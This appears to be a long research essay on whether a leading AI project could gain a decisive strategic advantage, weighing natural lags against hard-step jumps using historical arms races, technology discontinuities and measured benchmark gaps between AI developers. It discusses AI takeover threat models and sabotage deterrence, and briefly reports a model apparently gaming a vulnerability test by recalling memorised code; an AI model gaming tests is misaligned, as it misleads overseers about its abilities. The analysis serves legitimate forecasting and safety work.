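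In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving a rival state dominance, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

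Rivals could use weapons they already have, so they wouldn't need to go through takeoff themselves. This changes the timing in an important way. Counting from the start of its takeoff, the leader gets through only if

takeoff time + attack time < time for rivals to notice + time for them to act

Takeoff time no longer cancels out. Suppose rivals take two months to notice and four more to get ready to act. A leader that needs one month for takeoff and one for its attack finishes four months before they are ready. If takeoff lasts a year instead, they are ready seven months before the leader finishes its attack. Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff favours a single winner is therefore correct in this setting, for a reason that the Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out.

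Rivals may respond slowly even after they discover a secret AI project. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post on several ways the competition could end, cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and foreign inspections. The post suggests that a state caught with a secret AI project might gain a few more months by offering small concessions. Those months could be enough for a decisive lead if takeoff lasts less than a year.

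Rivals also might not act at all. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast that great powers would fear for their survival from the conclusion that they would use force. A government could be afraid of a rival's AI and still consider an attack on a nuclear power too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. Their claim seems most plausible when the danger is obvious, but by then the leader may have almost secured that advantage.

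*Against racing to AGI* also warns that deterrence could come to depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This could happen if better surveillance made covert sabotage difficult and projects became very resistant to cyberattacks. Security improvements that protect a project from theft could therefore leave its rivals with only drastic ways to stop it.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that states will race to build advanced AI because they expect whoever builds it first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. As part of an alternative to racing, they propose making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, resilience would make attacks take longer or defences take less time, which helps followers whether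 the leader is ahead because of a hard step or an ordinary lag.

Deterrence by sabotage depends more on which of the two causes produced the lead. If a project leads by an ordinary lag, its rivals can roughly predict what it will do next from its recent progress and their own. A project that completes a hard step in secret may give no such sign, and rivals could lose most of their warning time. The threat of sabotage would then be least reliable when rivals have the least chance of catching up on their own.

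## What past technology races and sudden jumps show

We need to know how far behind the leader the next project usually is to apply the natural-lag model, and how often a technology jumps and how long rivals then take to catch up to apply the hard-step model. We have historical evidence on both, though most of it comes from cases that people picked because they were striking.

### How far apart past rivals were

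In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important.

| Technology | Leader | Next | Gap | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
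| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | China, 1971 (Britain bought American missiles earlier) |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

The median gap is 20 months, but no race had a gap close to that. The follower took four months or less in three races and three years or more in the other three. Five of the six gaps are longer than three months, the lead that was enough in Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff.

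These cases are weak evidence, though, because there are only six and they weren't chosen at random. Even with a random sample of six such races, we could say with 97% confidence only that the true median lies between one and sixty months. (The median lies outside that range only if all six cases fall on the same side of the median, which has a chance of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.) But the same two rivals competed in every race, and four of the six technologies depend on rockets, so one country's strength in rocketry could affect several results. The list also leaves out technologies that only one side pursued.

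The gaps depend heavily on what counts as catching up. In 1953, about nine months after the first American fusion bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got some of its power from fusion. Bostrom's 36-month gap ends with a 1955 test, the first Soviet one in which fusion supplied most of the power. Using nine months instead would cut the median gap across all six races from 20 months to six and a half.

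Bostrom measures the gap in missiles by deployment dates. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post about mistaken beliefs in arms races, gives the dates of the first successful tests, August 1957 for the Soviet Union and November 1958 for the United States. By that measure the Soviet Union led by 15 months, but it gained little from being first. A 1961 estimate put its missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. American intelligence had expected it to have hundreds by about 1960.

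The third country came between 5 and 42 years after the leader, so the short gaps apply only to two rivals that were both spending heavily on the same goal. The wide spread between the six races is not good evidence for hard steps, because the races involved different technologies, some more expensive than others.

Bostrom's older examples have far longer lags. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and revealing the method was punishable by death. By one account, a Japanese expedition broke the monopoly around AD 300 by capturing silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft, though Bostrom warns that the story may not be true. China was making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans did not master it until the eighteenth century. Bostrom sees a long-term trend towards shorter lags as knowledge spreads faster.

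Secrecy helped protect silk, but someone who learned that silk came from a caterpillar still had to get the caterpillars. Public-key cryptography is closer to AI because it needs no special material. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered two of its most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known them since the early 1970s.

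That secret lead lasted only a few years, even though the academics didn't know anyone was ahead of them. Until the British work became public, anyone compiling a list like Bostrom's would have named the wrong leader. Historical records may therefore omit some leads that were kept secret.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) tries to count sudden jumps in technology. The researchers collected about ninety possible examples by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day.

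The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new figure surprising.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them. Twelve trends had a jump that was both large and robust, and the paper describes the ten events behind these jumps.

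| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
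| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

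Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large and robust jump, but the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They treat 32% as a rough upper limit for technology in general. If the 38 were the most promising of 200 similar trends, and none of the other 162 had such a jump, the true rate would be 6%.

Even technologies that seem like good candidates for sudden jumps often turn out to have progressed smoothly. *a prior for technological discontinuities* discusses another list of technologies, including seven that its author considered plausible big jumps and that AI Impacts had also investigated. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the seven. But it has found more jumps as it has done more research. It had earlier verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress and called them rare. By 2020, Grace thought they were more common than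 she used to believe, though still not that common.

Averaged across the trends, large and robust jumps account for about 14% of all progress. Jumps of every size were also much more frequent in features that are not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship, with an average of 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for the other trends. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. AI developers care a lot about general ability, so this is modest evidence against a jump there. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

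Some of the ten jumps needed no hard step. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range. When they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, all the earlier gains in speed appeared at once in the record for crossing it. Grace thinks people watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles for a similar reason.

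The hard-step model also requires that rivals can't soon follow, and AI Impacts did not measure how soon they did. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors, for example, was a great surprise, but it gave nobody a lasting lead because other researchers could quickly build on it. Physicists had thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, a related one passed 90 kelvin the next year, and others reached about 125 by 1988.

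The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. But it lost money for years, so rivals had little reason to copy it. Its size was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume steady growth, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if we extend the accelerating growth in the size of British warships. Very fast progress in AI might likewise continue an accelerating trend.

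A jump may still make ordinary lags more important. In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and says it needs checking. If it holds, a project that made a jump might also enter a period of faster growth before its rivals, so the jump and the ordinary lag would both increase its lead.

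### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb arguably fits both models. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison with AI concerns a different jump, in which a single reactor starts to sustain a chain reaction.

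The jump is much less clear when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence is weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that destroying cities with the wartime bombs cost about as much as ordinary firebombing, even including development costs. By 1950, when more than 100 nuclear weapons existed, they were about ten times cheaper. So the leader needed several years of production to get the full benefit of its discovery.

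The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, separates the work that needed insight from what he calls "grind", meaning steady progress through money and labour. Recognising fission took a hard insight. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and the chemist Otto Hahn recognised what was happening only in December 1938. He published almost immediately, and within about a week of the news getting out, three physicists independently saw that a chain reaction might be possible.

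Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on producing fissile material. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that the Hiroshima bomb needed, and separating it took about 60% of the project's budget. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4% of national income. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost, though Ord says that this understates how difficult the science was, because first-rate scientists were so scarce.

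The United States also built a plutonium bomb, for which the material was cheaper but the design was much harder. It used the uranium and plutonium bombs within three days of each other. So neither separating uranium nor designing the plutonium bomb was necessary for a project to succeed. Spending may explain part of the jump, since the United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the three before. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* raises the reverse possibility, that the government spent so much because it foresaw a jump.

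Smaller mistakes held several countries back. German scientists wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons and never tried graphite again, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. The Americans overlooked the right approach to a uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. Soviet scientists had considered only one way of arranging the fuel, so they thought a reactor needed enriched uranium until spies corrected them in 1943. We would expect differences like these under the natural-lag model.

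Soviet spies learned in March 1945 that implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, could be useful. By October, three months after the first American test, they had a very detailed description of the bomb itself. The Soviet Union still needed almost four more years to test its own, so most of its 49-month lag behind the United States came after it knew the design.

Uranium was one bottleneck, as the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. The head of the Soviet programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord reports estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years overall. Without spying, the gap might have been five or six years, still well short of the decade American officials expected.

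A late start may explain most of the 49-month gap between the first American and Soviet bomb tests. Ord dates the major American effort from September 1942, and the first test came 34 months later. The Soviet Union expanded its programme right after Hiroshima, in August 1945, and tested a bomb 48 months later. By those dates, the Soviet Union started about 35 months later and took about 14 months longer. The split is rough because a small Soviet team had been working since 1943.

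The start was late partly because governments were reluctant to spend so much on a bomb that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt. Germany considered a full programme but decided against one in 1942, so the United States had no serious competitor for most of the war.

The hard-step model explains why no country had a weak nuclear weapon first, and why the leader gained so much explosive power at once. It explains the four-year American monopoly less well, because the key insight was public and rivals soon had the rest. The natural-lag model explains the monopoly better, but not the size of the jump. The American lead also didn't compound as it would in an AI takeoff, because having a bomb doesn't make a country better at physics.

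Neither model explains why the US nuclear monopoly didn't lead to control of the world. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening or launching a nuclear attack to stop other countries from building bombs. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

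Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether an attack would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by destroying Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry to Germany, and might have responded to losing a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the second view would mean that the leader's attack took too long to prepare. We can't tell whether the American lead was too small or the United States was unwilling to use it.

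### Whether a thirty-year lead would have been enough

Kokotajlo bases his argument about AI on the claim that, in the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of the rest could have conquered the world. He compares countries using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He says that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. He thinks Germany in 1939 had roughly that advantage over the whole world of 1910.

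His best examples are ships and aircraft. He says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that later ships soon did the same to them. By obsolete he means roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. He also says that in a fight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only a lack of ammunition would limit the newer ones. AI Impacts' figures support this for the early decades of flight, when the speed record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year, or about 480 miles an hour over thirty years.

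These examples make it plausible that a thirty-year lead would have won control of the sea and the air. Conquering the world also means occupying land and governing people who resist, which neither example tests. Kokotajlo adds that small, advanced countries regularly defeated large empires. But better weapons were only part of the explanation for the Spanish conquests in America. One participant in the reading group pointed out that the Spanish also brought diseases to which they were immune and took their opponents' leaders hostage.

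The comparison with the past also assumes the weaker side has no warning. A real rival could watch the leader pull ahead over many years and would have time to copy it or find allies. No great power of the industrial era got thirty years ahead of all the others, so there is no direct historical test of the claim.

The longest of Bostrom's six gaps is only five years. For a gap of that length to equal thirty years of industrial-era progress, progress would have to be 6 times as fast as it was then. The median gap would require progress 18 times as fast, and a four-month gap 90 times as fast. Only the last two speeds are within the range that Kokotajlo assumes for AI.

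The calculation works only if lags stay the same length while progress speeds up, but the long-term record suggests that they shrink. Bostrom notes that farming took thousands of years to spread around the world, industry took hundreds and information technology took decades. These are very rough comparisons between different kinds of change.

Kokotajlo also considers why no country in the Industrial Revolution gained a decisive lead by keeping its inventions secret. He recalls, without being certain, that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. He isn't surprised that the laws failed, because secrets are much harder to keep in a whole economy than in an AI project.

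The atomic bomb weakens that distinction, though it is a fair one. The American project was a military secret with its main laboratory hidden in the desert, yet Soviet spies still got some of its most valuable designs within months. Kokotajlo uses the same case to argue that a leader can keep its lead despite spies. Both points are correct, because the Soviet Union got the designs quickly but still had to make the plutonium.

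### Software that a rival can copy in minutes

The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a stolen AI model, unlike plutonium, could be copied almost for free. The thief would still need many chips to run the copies, so a chip shortage could protect a leader as the uranium shortage did, but only from rivals that don't already have large data centres.

Ord expects spying to remain very effective. He thinks key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the atomic bomb. If so, a secret insight could protect a project's lead through a takeoff of a few weeks, but not through one lasting several years.

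AI developers also don't have to wonder whether a valuable product is possible, as governments did with the bomb. If the Soviet Union had begun its full effort in September 1942 and still taken 48 months, it would have been 14 months behind the United States instead of 49. It would probably have taken longer, because the country was fighting off an invasion and there was much less American work to steal in 1942. But the comparison suggests that much of the lag came from hesitation, and AI projects that are already spending heavily hesitate much less.

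None of the technologies in Bostrom's table or AI Impacts' list took over the research that improved it, so they provide no example of the feedback that could turn a short lag into an enormous gap in ability. History also provides few clean measurements of lags in software. A bomb or a satellite has a first successful test, but Bostrom notes that developers usually release software in stages and that competing products often do different things. The lag between two AI projects therefore depends heavily on which ability we measure.

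## What the measured gaps between AI developers show

Outsiders usually measure the lag between two AI developers by how much earlier the leader reached the follower's score on a set of tests.

### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

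Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day, because a developer's best score stays the same until it releases a better model. The size of a reported lag therefore depends on whether the lag is measured on the day of release or later.

The leader's scores also rise in steps, which can distort the measured lag by months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so the measured lag is 153 days.

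But Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, and the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5, had scored 150.0 in August. If the best score had risen in a straight line between those releases, it would have passed 151.6 around 24 September, and Kimi's lag would be 208 days. The shorter figure measures how much later people could use a model that good, while the longer one is probably closer to the gap between the two companies' research.

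### How far behind the followers are

A single model's lag can vary almost fourfold depending on the tests used. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the closed model that first reached its level on an Artificial Analysis index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills for V4 Pro and another Chinese model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine tests in five fields. Two of the nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on.

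That last detail may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that uses 17 tests, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on web pages that contain the answers. The lag may also be longer on private tests partly because they measure skills in which open models are weaker. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its main index so that developers can't train on most of it.

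Even on a new test, a model can score well by relying on memory. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model recalled contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this problem doesn't always make followers look better than they are.

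The best open-weight model lags by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). A model can score well on general tests and still be weak in this area. Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Yet UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models in cyber skills.

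Epoch AI finds that China as a whole lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

A shrinking gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the follower is fewer months behind, because scores on many tests can't rise above 100%. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

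### The leading laboratories are closer together

The lag between the leader and its nearest rival, usually another closed laboratory, matters most for who wins. The table shows how long other developers took to match four leading models, calculated from the dates and scores in Epoch AI's data.

| Leading model | Score | Time until others matched it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Google 103 days, Anthropic 182, Meta 244 |
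| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | OpenAI 23 days, Anthropic 79, Meta 141 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | Anthropic 56 days, Google 70, Meta 118 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | OpenAI 14 days |

The nearest rival needed between two weeks and three and a half months to catch up with the leader. Only Google's 103 days exceeded the three-month lead that was enough to pull decisively ahead in Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff. OpenAI and Google took the lead from each other four times between August 2025 and March 2026.

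These lags are quite uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's score, 146 to 158, is wider than the spread of scores in the table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on 24 November 2025. If it had scored a tenth of a point more, Anthropic's lag behind GPT-5 would have been 109 days instead of 182.

The leading models were still close together in late 2026. In October, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described the leaders as tied at 62, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead only when users set it to maximum effort (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

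Small differences on a general index are weak evidence about abilities that the index leaves out or covers badly, but they make it unlikely that any of these companies had already released a model far beyond everyone else's.

### Whether lags are shrinking

Some series show the gap clearly narrowing. In yaroslavvb's figures, the lag of open-weight models peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months by mid-2026. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had narrowed to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

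Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models lagged the state of the art by an average of three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months for the period since January 2026. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

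Whether the gap seems to have narrowed depends heavily on the starting date. yaroslavvb measured the widest gap on record for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of DeepSeek R1, only a month later. The gap therefore appears to fall steeply when measured from December 2024, but may not fall at all when measured from January 2025. Lags in cyber skills have probably shortened since 2025, but lags in general ability show no steady trend.

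A similar lag could matter more if AI progress sped up. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as open models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 21 times as long.

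Mozilla also finds that open models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection is unreliable because a few releases can change a fitted growth rate considerably.

### Rivals who matched a particular advance

Average lags combine many small improvements, but the hard-step model is about single advances. It therefore helps to know how soon a second developer had each advance, and whether that developer discovered it independently or copied it.

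OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025). OpenAI had said that it trained o1 to reason by trial and error with rewards, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek therefore knew that the method worked and roughly what it was, but had to work out much of the detail, which puts R1 somewhere between a rediscovery and a copy.

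Lambert says that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies did. All of them had seen o1, so seeing it doesn't by itself explain DeepSeek's speed. DeepSeek published the weights of its model, R1, so the advance was soon available to other developers. Reasoning was a large step forward, but it put OpenAI only months ahead of its fastest follower.

The gap was even smaller in a mathematical example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This statement about the limits of algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s. The timing suggests that progress common to both companies had brought the problem within reach.

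The release dates don't show when each company found its proof. The announcements came hours apart, but the discoveries could have been weeks apart, in either order. OpenAI might have already had a finished proof and published it after Anthropic published, in which case its discovery was independent. It could also have learned something useful about Anthropic's work beforehand.

Researchers dispute whether an idea passed between projects in the case of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.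 OpenAI denies having seen that work.

If Buckmaster is right, a rumour was enough for two researchers to lose their lead before they had published anything, and if OpenAI is right, two groups independently found similar methods within months. Either account is evidence against the claim that a project could keep such a step to itself. In November, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, so they were still able to compete after being overtaken once.

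The example of mathematics may overstate how easily ideas spread between AI developers. A sentence about the right approach can save another mathematician months of work, but a developer who learns a method for training a large model may also need data, chips and a great deal of engineering to use it.

### Two recent jumps

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its ability to attack software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Seven months is large in a field where a lead of two months is common, but tiny compared with the jumps of ten years or more counted in AI Impacts' history.

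Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe Mythos in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a similar ability. In one test reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be chance.

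GLM-5.3 came out in August, only about four months after Mythos. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in this field, an open-weight model should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. Either Z.ai learned from Anthropic's success, or whatever produced the jump was becoming available to everyone. The single test may overstate GLM-5.3's ability, since on Barry's wider measure it is six to seven months behind, but that is still well short of 11 months.

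The other jump is in paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Scores on this index have been rising very quickly, so a model with twice the score of another may be only months ahead. If scores grew exponentially between October 2025 and November 2026, they doubled about every three months, so Fable 5.2 was about three months ahead. If they rose in a straight line, it was about six and a half months ahead. Both estimates include Fable 5.2's own result in the trend, which makes its lead look shorter.

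Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored about 21%. Anthropic presumably has access to all its own methods, so at least some of the difference between its two models must come from something other than secret methods, such as their size, their release dates or how much computing power each uses on a task. To close the gap, a rival might have to spend more rather than discover something. The result is evidence of a lead, but not clear evidence of a hard step.

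### Large steps and small ones in algorithms

The history of AI algorithms also provides a test of Hanson's expectation that many small gains drive progress. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where that gain came from.

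The researchers trained small models with and without important innovations, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other published innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from improvements that become more valuable as models get larger. By far the most important was the move from an older type of network, which processes text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With the effect of model size included, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

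For example, if a new design's advantage grew with the fifth root of the computing power used, a training run 100,000 times as large would make that advantage ten times as big. A design that looked like a useful improvement when tested on a small model would then look like a breakthrough at full scale.

This is better evidence for large steps than citation counts are. The transformer contributed more than dozens of other design changes combined, and its full value appeared only later, somewhat as in Bostrom's example of hidden progress. But the step was not exclusive to one developer, because researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

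But the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a project with more computing power gains more from it than a rival that understands it equally well.

### What the measurements miss

Published lags are measured between released models, but laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes. The true lag is the measured lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for four months before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one, the measured lag of 64 days would mean a true lag of about five months.

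As with Mythos, a leading developer may keep a model from the general public because it is unusually capable. If that becomes more common, lags between released models will increasingly understate the true gap between developers, most of all in the period before a takeoff.

Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints that Chinese laboratories distil American models, meaning that they train their own models on the American models' outputs. To the extent this is true, the measured lag depends on the leader selling access to its models, and could grow if the leader stopped. The gaps are wider on private tests, which we would expect if distillation passes on familiar skills better than general ability, but we would also expect this if developers tuned their models for public tests.

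Computing power is unequal too. The AI Index puts private American investment in AI at 23 times China's, and American restrictions limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. So part of the seven-month average gap probably reflects a shortage of hardware rather than ideas.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a model's ability is only loosely related to the computing power used to train it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, close to the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and used about eleven times as much computing power. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, used about eight times as much as GPT-5 but scored only 147.4. Epoch AI marks its computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the differences are large enough that the pattern would hold even if the figures were considerably wrong. A project that is short of chips can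 make up much of the difference within months by developing better methods or copying them.

### How the evidence fits the two models

| What would distinguish the models | What has happened | Better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match an advance | Mostly two weeks to ten months | Natural lags |
| The leader's results compared with the trend | Mostly close to it, but seven months above it in exploiting software flaws | Natural lags, with an exception |
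| How rivals catch up | Sometimes faster than the trend, after a leader has shown what is possible | Hard steps that are easy to copy |
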